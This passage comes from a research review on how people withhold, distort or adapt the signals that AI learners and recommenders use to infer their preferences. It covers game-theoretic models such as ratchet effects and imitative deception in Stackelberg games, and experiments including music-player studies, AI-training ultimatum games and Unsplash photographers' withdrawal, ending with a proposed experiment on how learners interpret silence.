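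Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that people have more control over a pedagogic robot even when its model of them is inaccurate. But people can use that control only if they know how the robot will interpret each action. In the paper's calculation, the teacher works this out by imagining a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If those mistakes are rare, putting the first block at the side has a tiny advantage for someone who wants the wide shape, and only an extremely rational person would notice it. The paper tests its method on simulated people, so it doesn't show whether real people would find the right move. A designer could avoid the problem by telling people how the robot will interpret their actions.

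### Learning each other's habits

In other recent work, the person and the machine learn to understand each other over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preference can change every round. Each action both earns reward and sends a signal, and the players start with no agreement about what the signals mean.

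They give learning rules for both players that earn, on average over a long game, at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. Their approach relies on the person changing strategy rarely and the assistant adapting quickly. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which most reward learners never do. Agreeing on what signals mean therefore remains difficult even when the players share interests and follow rules designed for the purpose.

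In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The task had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The assistant practised with a simulated player based on imitating real ones, so the researchers didn't have to assume that people were purely literal or perfect teachers.

With the assistant, the simulated player completed 80% of the house in 158 building actions, compared with 71% in about 200 actions without it. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

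This suggests that learning from how people behave can work better than choosing a formula for their behavior in advance. But Laidlaw and colleagues stress that an assistant may perform badly if its model of people is wrong. They also didn't compare literal and pedagogic readings. None of these newer papers repeats Milli and Dragan's comparison with new human demonstrations.

### Silence, further levels and conflicting interests

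Everyone in the tile experiment had to give a demonstration, so the data include no cases of silence, but the theorem applies to any set of actions, including doing nothing. A pedagogic robot that assumes an attentive teacher would have corrected it may learn a lot from silence, but it may be badly misled if the teacher wasn't paying attention. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern with the meta-choice. Assuming that people had chosen their type of feedback carefully caused large errors when they hadn't. How large the errors would be with real people's silence is unknown.

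The theorem also compares only neighbouring levels of reasoning. H₁ teaches a literal robot, and R₁ expects that. Someone who knows the robot is pedagogic may reason one level further and choose signals to suit it. The proof doesn't rule out that these signals would work badly on a literal robot. In the block example, people who had learned to start on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one would get the tall shape from either robot, but would still fail to get the wide one from the literal robot.

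The second line of the proof also depends on shared payoffs, because it assumes that when people adjust their signals to suit themselves, the robot benefits too. If people would rather the robot got something wrong, the same adjustment can make its inferences worse.

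## When a person gains by distorting or withholding signals

Teaching a learner your preferences makes sense when it acts to satisfy them and the available signals can express them. People may instead mislead a learner that responds too crudely to honest signals, or one that uses what it learns against them, as a shop does when it raises prices for keen customers. People hide what they like in both cases, but the consequences are very different.

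### A service with one button

Suppose a video service judges how much people like cat videos by whether they click on one. A third of its users are fans who want cats to fill 60% of their feed, a third are moderates who want 10%, and a third want none. The service tries to please everyone by giving all the people who click the average share wanted by that group, and doing the same for people who don't click.

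If everyone who likes cats clicks, the service gives people who click a feed with 35% cats and everyone else a feed with none. Moderates want 10%, so they end up 25 points from their preferred share if they click but only 10 points away if they stay silent. They therefore stop clicking. Once the service infers that only fans click, it gives fans 60%. It gives silent users 5%, because half of them are now moderates and half want no cats.

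| | Share wanted | Share received if moderates click | After moderates go silent | After the service adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 60% | 35% | 35% | 60% |
| Moderates | 10% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| People who want no cats | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Average error | | 16.7 points | 11.7 points | 3.3 points |

Withholding has improved the service. Moderates want nearly the same feed as people who want no cats, so if the service can only offer two feeds, these groups should share one. Only the people who want no cats are worse off, because they now see a few. The arrangement is also stable, because a moderate who clicked would get a feed with 60% cats.

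### What the old log can't tell a new system

Suppose the service then buys better software that can choose a different share for every user. It trains the software on the old log, in which moderates never clicked on a cat video. If the software treats the absence of clicks as dislike, it will show moderates no cat videos, which is further from what they want than the 5% they had before. A more sophisticated interpretation of the log wouldn't help much, because moderates have the same cat-video clicks as people who want no cats.

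Cen and colleagues analyse this problem using a platform that earns a point for every click and classifies users as watching only horror, only comedy or anything. In a version of their example with invented numbers, the platform has ten films of each genre, and a user likes eight of the horror films and four of the comedies. If the user clicks on everything they like, the platform classifies them as watching anything, and they enjoy 60% of its recommendations. If they ignore the comedies, it recommends only horror, so they enjoy 80% and the platform also gets more clicks.

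Now suppose the platform considers removing six comedies as toxic, and these are the six that this user dislikes. The log shows no interest in comedy, so the platform expects to gain nothing from this user. But after the removal, the user could ignore horror instead and enjoy every recommendation. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can predict its current payoff correctly and still expect a loss from a change that would raise its payoff.

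A more flexible model of the user doesn't solve this. Even if the model can match any behaviour almost exactly, a tiny change to the algorithm can make a strategic user behave completely differently, so the prediction can be badly wrong. If users are naive, a sufficiently detailed model makes the prediction as accurate as the platform wants.

A richer model of users can reduce the platform's payoff. The horror fan who ignores comedies relies on the platform misreading their tastes. If engineers add a category that fits this behaviour better but gives the user a worse feed, the user has to distort their behaviour further to avoid being placed in it, and the platform may lose clicks.

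### Users who exaggerate their differences

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, also study a service whose goals are the same as its users'. It announces how it will turn viewing records into recommendations, observes each new user during a short trial, and then settles on one kind of content for them. Users therefore have a reason to make their records look typical of their own group.

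In the paper's main example, a majority and a minority each have their own kind of video, and both groups like mainstream videos. Suppose members of the minority enjoy 90% of mainstream videos, 90% of minority videos and no majority videos. The trial is so short that people watch at most one video on average, and later recommendations count for twice as much as the trial. After the trial, the service recommends minority videos to anyone who watched a minority video or watched nothing, and majority videos to everyone else.

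If a minority user watches only what they enjoy, there is a 19% chance that their record will contain mainstream videos but no minority ones. The service would then classify them as a majority user. If each enjoyed video is worth 1 point, that mistake loses them 1.8 points, for an expected loss of about 0.35. They lose only 0.3 points by skipping every mainstream video, so they skip videos they would have enjoyed.

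Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users will watch every minority video they are offered, including ones they dislike. That doesn't follow from this example, because a user who avoids mainstream videos will get minority recommendations even if they watch nothing. It would follow if the service assumed that users with empty records belonged to the majority. Minority users could then identify themselves only by watching a minority video, so watching one they disliked would be worthwhile and skipping mainstream videos would achieve nothing. How people distort their behaviour therefore depends on what the service infers from an empty record.

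Exaggeration can also hurt other members of the same group. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if the other members stopped. The exaggeration makes the group's tastes look more extreme than they are, so the service is less likely to recognise a member with an ordinary viewing record.

### A seller who charges enthusiasts more

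Suppose half of an online shop's visitors would pay up to $100 for a coat and the other half up to $60. The shop's software treats repeated visits to the coat's page as a sign of enthusiasm. While people browse freely, the shop charges the enthusiasts $100 and everyone else $60, and earns an average of $80 per visitor.

An enthusiast who looks at the coat only once saves $40. When all enthusiasts do this, the software can no longer identify them. The shop then does best by charging everyone $60, since a price of $100 would earn an average of only $50 per visitor. Its income falls to $60 per visitor, and the enthusiasts keep all the money it loses. By contrast, when moderates hid their taste from the video service, the service also benefited.

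Hiding doesn't always protect the enthusiasts. If they made up 70% of visitors, the shop would charge everyone $100 and the other 30% would buy nothing. Those visitors would gain by proving they can't pay that much, perhaps with a student card.

The two examples also differ in whether people would use a more precise signal. Moderates would press a button marked "a few cat videos, please", because it would get them exactly 10%, but no enthusiast would press one marked "I would pay more than $60". Designers who don't know why people are holding back could therefore offer a more precise signal and see whether anyone uses it. This is only a rough test, because people may ignore a new button out of habit or distrust.

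Cen and colleagues similarly distinguish a platform whose models can't represent a user from one whose models do represent the user but whose algorithm responds badly to honest behaviour. They add that people may have moods that the platform can't detect. Someone who usually buys everyday clothes but needs an outfit for a wedding may worry that the shop will show them formal wear for months. This is closer to the video service's problem than to the seller's, because the shopper would happily explain if they could.

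### The ratchet effect

The penalty for revealing something often comes later. In a planned economy, a factory that beats its production target can expect a higher target next year. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Factories respond by producing less than they could, which economists call the ratchet effect.

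*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who sets the terms one period at a time and doesn't know how productive a firm is. Suppose the planner pays 4 for each unit and charges a fixed fee of 8. Producing y units costs an unproductive firm y²/2 and a productive firm y²/4. The unproductive firm earns the most by making 4 units, which lets it break even. The productive firm earns the most by making 8.

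If the productive firm makes 8 units, the planner will realise it is productive and raise next year's fee to 16, which takes all its profit. If it makes only 4 and the planner believes it is unproductive, the fee will stay at 8.

| Productive firm's profit | If it makes 8 units this year | If it makes 4 units this year |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 8 | 4 |
| Next year | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 12 |

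The firm gives up 4 now to gain 8 later. To make honesty as profitable as hiding, the planner would have to raise this year's payment to about 5.7 per unit, because hiding would then cost the firm 8.

A sensible planner will suspect that some firms with low output are hiding their productivity. Freixas and colleagues show that a productive firm always hides when it loses little by doing so compared with what it gains next year, and always reveals itself when it loses a lot. In between, it chooses at random, so low output is some evidence of low productivity but not proof.

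The planner would do at least as well if it could promise in advance how it would use the information. Freixas and colleagues suggest reasons why planners rarely do this. The planner may break the promise, or a successor may not feel bound by it. Detailed long-term plans take a lot of work to draw up, and the planner may learn something new that makes it regret them. A company with a learning system faces similar difficulties because it can change its software or its management at any time.

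The paper gives the example of an efficient typist who quickly ends up with too much work. A warehouse worker has the same problem if an AI scheduler sets future quotas based on how fast they pack. Working slowly may cost them a bonus this week, but it protects them from a harder quota for months. The scheduler will then underestimate how fast they can work, and collecting more of the same data won't correct the mistake.

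### Buyers who can prove part of the truth

The enthusiasts in the coat example could only hide facts about themselves. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) consider buyers who can also prove such facts. Suppose there is one seller, and the most a buyer would pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the seller knows nothing else about the buyer, it charges 1/2.

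If buyers can only prove their exact value or say nothing, disclosure never helps them. A buyer who reveals a value of 0.8 will pay 0.8 and gain nothing from the purchase. Silence doesn't help either if the seller assumes that anyone who stays silent has a value of 1 and charges them 1. Buyers can then lose everything they would otherwise have gained.

Buyers do better if they can prove that their value lies in a range. In one equilibrium, they use the ranges 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on. The seller's best response is to charge the bottom of each range and sell to everyone in it. Buyers with values above 1/2 pay the same price as before, and those with values below 1/2 now buy too. The average buyer's gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, and the seller's revenue rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

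These ranges don't unravel, because buyers at the bottom of a range have no reason to leave it. A buyer with a value just over 1/2 already pays 1/2, and would pay no less after proving their exact value. In the standard disclosure game, by contrast, the sender earns more whenever the receiver's belief becomes more favorable.

Competition helps buyers even when disclosure is all-or-nothing. Suppose a buyer strongly prefers one of two shops. They can say nothing to their favourite and prove their preference to the other shop, which will cut its price to win them over. The favourite correctly interprets the silence as a sign of strong preference, but it has to compete with the other shop's offer. In Ali and colleagues' example, the favourite's price falls from 2 to 1.

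These results depend on verifiable signals, which people rarely have for their preferences. The results for a single seller are the more relevant ones for people who give feedback to an AI system they can't easily replace.

### Imitating another type

Hiding information usually leaves a learner unsure, but imitating someone with different preferences can leave it confident and wrong. Economists study this in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. If the leader doesn't know what the follower wants, it can try to learn from the follower's responses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu et al., 2019) shows how a follower can exploit this by consistently responding as if it had different preferences.

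In their example, a ranger can patrol only one of two areas, and a poacher chooses one to raid. At ordinary prices, a successful raid earns the poacher 1 in either area. When prices change, it earns him 3 in the first area and 1/3 in the second. He always loses 1 if caught. If the ranger knew that prices had changed, she would patrol the first area three quarters of the time, and the poacher would earn nothing on average wherever he went. At ordinary prices, she would divide her time equally.

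When prices change, the poacher therefore acts as if they were ordinary. The ranger learns the wrong preferences and patrols each area half the time. The poacher raids the first area and earns 1 on average, while the ranger's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. The ranger can't detect the deception from the poacher's behaviour, because a poacher facing ordinary prices would be just as happy to raid the first area.

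The poacher can imitate only one other type, but in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the follower can imitate any preferences. The paper's example of how much the follower can gain is equivalent to haggling. Suppose an AI purchasing agent is trying to learn the smallest share of a $100 profit that a supplier will accept. The supplier would settle for $10 but rejects every offer below $90, so the agent concludes that $90 is the minimum and pays it. The supplier gets nine times what it would have got by responding honestly. A supplier willing to settle for $1 would get 90 times as much.

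Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always calculate the best preferences to imitate, or nearly the best, in a reasonable amount of time. If the leader learns only from the follower's responses, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least as much as she could guarantee herself against the most hostile opponent. In the haggling example that guarantee is zero, so it gives the agent no protection.

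Both papers probably overstate how easy this is in practice. They count only the final outcome, but a supplier who rejects offers for months loses sales while the agent is learning. The follower also has to know what the leader wants and how it learns.

Deception can also help the learner. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an honest follower would betray a cooperative leader, so the leader doesn't cooperate and both get −2. If the follower imitates someone who prefers cooperation, the leader cooperates. The follower has to cooperate too for the imitation to be convincing, so both get −1.

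### Whether one person's effect is worth the effort

One objection to all these models is that ordinary people won't bother to distort or withhold signals. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicts that users will have very limited ability to reason about a recommender, and suggests that those who do try to influence it will often be cooperative, for example by promoting creators they like. One person's signals may also seem too few to matter in a system with millions of users.

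Whether a person gains by distorting or withholding signals depends on whether the system is personalised. Suppose the video service showed everybody the same feed, based on the average wish of a million users. A fan who asked for 100% cats instead of 60% would raise the share by 0.00004 percentage points, too little to justify any effort. In the personalised version, a moderate's click initially raised their own share from 0% to 35%. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's model accounts for the effort of behaving strategically, but skipping a video takes almost none.

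Many systems combine the two approaches by using everyone's data to learn what a click usually means, then applying the result to each user's own clicks. Haupt and colleagues' model works this way. A single user can't change the service's rule but can change which recommendations it gives them. When many users do this, the data change and so does the rule. The video service stopped treating clicks as a sign of mild interest because a third of its users stopped clicking, although none of them was trying to change the system.

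The objection is much stronger for pooled training, in which one person's signals have little effect on what that person receives. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that learns from everyone's ratings and explores too little to discover niche tastes. When everyone rates honestly, the majority get their favourite items and the minority get popular items that they don't like. Members of the minority have a good reason to change their ratings, but they would have to coordinate, because one person acting alone would achieve almost nothing. RLHF is mostly pooled too, since each annotator's rankings are combined with many others. By contrast, a household robot may get most of its evidence about what a family wants from that family's own signals.

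The amount of reasoning required also varies. A moderate needs only a rough belief, such as "if I click on this, I'll get too many of them". Cen and colleagues designed their music-player experiment to test whether ordinary listeners act on such beliefs. Choosing the best false preferences to imitate is much harder, so this kind of deception is more likely to come from a company with a lot of money at stake, or from software that negotiates on someone's behalf.

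## Whether people change their behaviour when they know an AI is learning

Models of strategic users assume that people notice how a system uses their signals and adjust their behaviour in response. Several research groups have tested this, mostly with recommenders and bargaining games, and generally found that people behave differently when they think an AI is learning from them. It is harder to establish why. Some people help the AI learn by giving it more signals or clearer ones. Some send signals they wouldn't otherwise send, to change what it does later. Others hide information from it or stop interacting with it.

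### Helping a music player learn

Cen and colleagues built a music player similar to Spotify and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random from a pool of popular tracks, regardless of what listeners did, so nobody rated more songs because its picks had improved. The researchers analysed data from 657 people after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

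The researchers told about half of the listeners that the study was testing a system that would learn each person's tastes and recommend music at the end. They told the rest that the aim was to learn what the general population likes. In the first session, everyone used the player as they would normally use a music service. Before the second, the researchers told some listeners that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and told the rest nothing new.

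People who thought the music player tracked their likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked their listening time. Listeners given no new information were in between, about three ratings from either group. Expecting personal recommendations added 3.6 ratings and 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song. Listeners who expected them also spent less time on each song, as if they were sorting through the music to train the player instead of enjoying it.

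Cen and colleagues showed that the number of songs people leave unrated depends on what they believe about the learner. The two groups heard songs from the same pool and presumably had similar tastes, but one gave little more than half as many ratings as the other. A learner that treated missing ratings as indifference would infer that the group with fewer ratings cared less about music. The study had no independent measure of what anyone thought of a song, so it couldn't check whether people misreported their tastes, and the group that gave more ratings was not necessarily less honest.

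Information about what the algorithm watched changed behaviour by similar amounts whether or not listeners expected recommendations, and Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two treatments. If listeners only wanted better recommendations for themselves, the information should have mattered only to those who expected them. There were only about 110 people in each of the six groups, and the reported standard errors suggest that the experiment could easily have missed an interaction of three ratings. But it would almost certainly have detected an effect limited to people who expected recommendations, because the gap between "likes" and "listening time" would then have been about eleven ratings for them and zero for everyone else.

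Cen and colleagues suggest that listeners brought habits from real music services, where they had learned to see likes as the best way to influence recommendations. A simpler possibility is that people with nothing to gain were still willing to help the study learn from them, and saw little point in pressing a button that the algorithm mostly ignored. Neither explanation involves much self-interest, but even helpful listeners broke the usual assumption that a person's signals don't depend on how the learner will use them.

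Listeners may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Telling people that an algorithm pays attention to likes is close to asking them for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls such as "pause" and "back", which nobody had mentioned. This is their best evidence, because each listener saw only one description of the study's purpose and had little reason to guess that the description should affect their clicking.

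Their other arguments are weaker. They note that the listening-time group gave fewer likes although its instructions didn't mention likes, but someone eager to please could have worked out that likes now mattered less. They also call a change in the spread of listening times significant, although they report a p-value of 0.06. Finally, they argue that demand effects wouldn't differ between young and old listeners. Expecting recommendations made people under 35 mainly skip more and people over 35 mainly rate more, but only the difference in skipping was statistically significant, and people of different ages may have different ideas of how to be helpful.

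Comparing frequent and infrequent users of music services gives better evidence of self-interest. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 ratings for people who used such services more than once a week and 1.5 for the others. People who care more about recommendations apparently put more effort into getting good ones.

### Hiding from recommenders at home

After the sessions, Cen and colleagues asked listeners whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were ambiguous.

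These figures are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of both kinds of behaviour, such as avoiding an advertisement for fear of getting more like it, which may have prompted some people to agree.

The answers are more useful for showing what people do. One listener gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved punk and wanted more of it. Another sometimes didn't press the button for a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. A third deliberately clicked "like" on things they disliked on YouTube and left videos playing in an empty room, hoping to be too unpredictable for the algorithm to classify.

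People who hide something from an AI aren't always trying to stop it learning about them. Some people opened links from friends in a second account, or worried when a friend with different tastes searched for something on their phone. A click on a friend's link would have been misleading evidence about their own tastes, so withholding it helps the recommender. Someone who uses private browsing for an embarrassing search withholds evidence the recommender could have used, but the recommender receives no data in either case.

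People also have to guess what their actions will do. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) discusses the informal beliefs about how an algorithm works, or "folk theories", that guide them. It cites research on TikTok users who thought the platform was suppressing content from marginalised groups, and so chose whom to follow and what to share partly to influence other people's feeds. If someone's theory is wrong, a carefully chosen signal may lead the system to infer something they didn't intend.

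### Steering an AI towards fairness

Pressing a like button takes almost no effort, so a stronger test is whether people will give up money to influence a learner. A series of experiments at Washington University in St. Louis tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often turn down very unequal offers, though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer.

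In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They told 110 of these people that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed a webcam icon on the screen as a reminder. This group rejected offers of $3 or less significantly more often than the control group did, but the groups did not differ on larger offers.

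This could have been a sensible investment. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, and the researchers promised to raise this to 15% in the later session. If every amount came up equally often, rejecting all the offers of $3 or less would have cost a participant about 5 cents on average. If the AI had then offered them $5 instead of $2, they would have earned 45 cents more.

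The second experiment, with 339 people, therefore included a group who thought that only other participants would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training the AI for themselves, so their own future earnings can't have been the only motive.

In all five experiments reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people rejected more unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI. In one version, the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI, which made little difference, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, they also removed the webcam icon in case people were reacting to a feeling of being watched. The effect persisted without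 the icon.

An AI that learned from these responses would overestimate how strongly people object to unfair offers in ordinary play. It is uncertain how far this applies to larger amounts. Rejecting an unfair offer cost people at most 15 cents, and Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake.

Participants also weren't told how the AI would learn. If it learned to make the smallest offer that people would accept, rejecting low offers would make it more generous, but if it learned to copy whatever proposals it saw, rejecting them might achieve nothing. The participants changed their behaviour without knowing which applied, so they can't have been responding to a particular inference rule.

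### Calculation, display or habit

To test whether people were calculating, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, switched the AI's role. It would now learn to respond to proposals, including those the participants would make in a later session. Participants could then keep nearly all the money if the AI accepted anything, so accepting unfair offers while training it would pay them both now and later. Across three experiments, people training the AI still rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

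This is evidence against the idea that people work out which signals will earn them the most. People may still steer the AI for other reasons, because someone who thinks an AI should stand up for fair shares would also reject low offers. But models in which a person chooses the most profitable preferences to imitate require a calculation that these participants either didn't do or didn't act on.

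People may instead have wanted to look good. Removing the webcam icon doesn't rule this out, because participants still knew that the researchers were recording their choices. The control group knew this too, so being in a study can't explain the difference, but the idea of teaching a machine may have made the moral side of the game more prominent. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to turn down unfair offers.

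Habit may explain why the change in behaviour persisted. In the 2024 experiments, participants came back two or three days later and the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become habitual, although the first session took only about five minutes. People may instead have decided which offers were acceptable and seen no reason to change their minds.

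Many participants may also have had no settled view of what counts as an acceptable offer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF annotators often have no real preference about what they are judging, or construct one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. If people had no preference at all and answered randomly, the groups should not have differed. But a preference constructed on the spot could easily depend on whether someone has just mentioned training an AI.

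Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions after an interval, reasoning that genuine preferences should be stable over time. The ultimatum-game players appear to pass this test, since they behaved much the same way days later. But the preference they showed depended on what the researchers had told them before the first session. A stable answer can therefore show that someone has settled on it, but not that they would have given it if no AI had been learning from it.

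Another of their tests is to ask the same question in different words, since a genuine preference shouldn't depend on the wording. The test is less useful when one version mentions that an AI is learning. People might change their answer because they have no firm preference and the wording influenced them, or because they have a very firm one and their answer now has different consequences. Researchers would have to vary the consequences separately from the wording to tell the two cases apart.

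### People who read the notice

In most of these studies, participants learned about the AI from required instructions. Websites usually put such information in a consent notice that people can ignore. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read about how the AI would use their data. Most agreed to contribute but didn't read the information. They behaved much like participants who knew nothing about the training, whereas those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

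Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data only if they engage with the information. But participants in this experiment chose whether to read the notice, and those who did may be more careful than others or care more about fairness, so they might have rejected more offers anyway. In a second experiment, the researchers compared a brief notice with a detailed one and found similar reading times and changes in behaviour. This suggests the length of a notice matters little, but it doesn't show that reading causes the change.

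Because researchers in the earlier experiments decided at random who would learn about the training, the results show that this information can change behaviour when people have to see it. It is still unclear whether the people who skipped the notice in 2026 would have reacted the same way if they had read it. Researchers could find out by requiring a random half of participants to read the notice and pass a short test on it.

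A learner that relies on consent notices will probably receive a mixture of ordinary behaviour and behaviour that people have adapted to the learner, so it can't apply the same correction to everyone. Notices are also a poor way to tell people how their silence will be interpreted. If a company states in its terms of service that it will treat a missing rating as dislike, most users won't change their behaviour.

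### Acting on a prediction that is already fixed

People may also adjust their behaviour to an AI when doing so can't influence it. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from philosophy. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The AI has already made its prediction, so taking both boxes always yields a dollar more than taking only Box B.

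In the first study, 41% of people took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided its contents. In the second, 42–45% did so with an AI and 15% with a random device. No AI actually predicted anything, and the researchers told participants nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy.

One explanation is that people expected the prediction to match their choice. If the probability of a match is p, someone who treats their choice as evidence of the prediction will expect 3p dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) from both boxes. Box B alone is better only if p is above two thirds. Participants in the second study thought on average that the AI would be right about 62–63% of the time, slightly below that threshold, and estimates didn't differ significantly between those who took one box and those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people link the prediction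 to their own choice through a sense of what they are going to do.

In the fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, Box B was empty every time, but 31% still took only Box B, down from about half.

This was not strategic feedback, because no AI was learning and nobody could change its prediction. But it does suggest that people can believe a machine knows them well with no evidence except the label "AI". Someone who believes this about a recommender may not bother to hide a preference, because they expect the system to infer it anyway. Predictions attributed to humans can have the same effect. In imagined scenarios such as a job interview, 37% of people made the equivalent choice when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

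### Leaving the dataset

The best evidence that people leave a platform over AI training comes from photographers on Unsplash, a website where people share photographs that anyone can use for free. In August 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work wasn't.

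The affected photographers left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who remained active uploaded about 40% fewer photographs a month. People with professional equipment cut back more than amateurs. Those with several photographs in the dataset reduced their uploads by almost twice as much as those with only one. The affected photographers didn't change how much they posted on Instagram, so they hadn't simply lost interest in photography.

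Experimenter demand can't explain these results, because the photographers were not taking part in an experiment. But Unsplash included only pictures that its editors had already singled out, so the affected photographers were probably more successful than average. The comparison therefore assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways over time. The effect grew stronger when more capable image generators became widely known, which suggests that the photographers were reacting to AI.

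Most of the photographers had already agreed to let anyone use their pictures, even commercially. The dataset contained only information about the pictures, such as keywords and colours, and not the pictures themselves. The main change was that Unsplash had openly invited companies to train AI on the photographers' work.

These photographers were probably protecting their income rather than concealing what they like, and a photograph is not a statement of preference. The study is still relevant to reward learners because the people who left differed from those who stayed. Peukert and colleagues found that new uploads became about 30% less novel, mostly because different people were now contributing. If the users who object most to a reward learner stop giving it feedback, the remaining feedback will come from people who object less. A learner that treats an absence of complaints as approval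 will then be most wrong about the people who left.

People who stay haven't necessarily consented. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses interviews to describe the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they knew about it and could. One volunteer knew her work helped train language models but had no way to stop it. Unsplash's photographers could delete their accounts, but someone whose employer has installed a learning system may only be able to distort or withhold the signals it learns from.

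### The missing experiment on silence

No published experiment seems to test how people respond when they are told that an AI interprets their silence. In the music experiment, Cen and colleagues told listeners that the player would learn from their listening time, but said nothing about unrated songs. Benndorf and colleagues told workers how a computerised employer would pay those who stayed silent, but the workers were hiding numbers the researchers had given them rather than their own preferences.

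A music player would also be a good setting for the missing experiment. Before mentioning any AI, researchers could have people rank 40 songs. To encourage honest rankings, they could pick two of the songs at random and play each person the one they had ranked higher. Unlike Cen and colleagues, they would then have a measure of each person's tastes to compare with later signals.

Next, people would hear the same songs and could like them, dislike them or leave them unrated. The researchers would randomly assign each person to a player that ignores unrated songs, counts them as dislikes or counts them as likes. They would explain the player's rule in one sentence and check that people had understood it. The player would have to follow the stated rule, because participants who suspected a trick might ignore the rule. Half of the participants would then get an hour of music based on what the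 player had learned, while the other half would get a random selection and know it was random.

To measure whether people misled the player, researchers should compare its conclusions with the original rankings rather than count ratings. An honest listener can save effort by rating only the songs they like if silence counts as a dislike, or only the songs they dislike if silence counts as a like. The number of ratings can differ between these two cases even though the player learns the same thing.

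The results could also help to separate the rival explanations:

| Why people change their signals | What the researchers would see |
|---|---|
| To get better music for themselves | A change mainly among people who will get the player's recommendations |
| To help or please the researchers | A similar change whether or not they will get recommendations |
| Habit | A change that continues in a later session, after the player stops interpreting silence |
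| No settled preference | A change mainly for songs that people rank differently when asked again |

A second version would give people a reason to hide their preferences. At the end, the player could sell downloads and charge more for songs that it predicts a person loves. People would then gain by seeming less keen, and many would presumably press "dislike" for their favourites. To test unraveling, the researchers would have to replace the buttons with a signal that people can't fake. They could let people reveal or withhold their original rank for a song, but not change it. If the player were programmed to treat a withheld rank as a sign that the song was the person's favourite, people should in theory reveal every rank except the highest.

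The researchers could also create innocent silence by making the reveal button fail to appear for a random share of songs, without the player knowing which. In Dye's model, people should hide more as this share rises. By varying the share, the researchers could find out how large it must be before people start deliberately staying silent.

Such an experiment would need about 2,600 participants to be as precise as Cen and colleagues' measurement of the effect of expecting recommendations. To find out whether people change their signals for their own benefit, researchers have to compare the effect of the silence rule on people who will get recommendations with its effect on people who won't. If participants are equally likely to get either version of each treatment, the standard error of this comparison is twice that of a single treatment's effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times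 as many people.

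## Inference rules that withstand withholding by one person

People who gain by withholding a signal have no reason to stop unless the learner changes how it responds. Designers can try to give the learner a truthful rule, an inference rule under which revealing more never leaves a person worse off by their own standards, so nobody gains by withholding. A rule that is truthful for one person may still not be strategyproof when it combines several people's reports.

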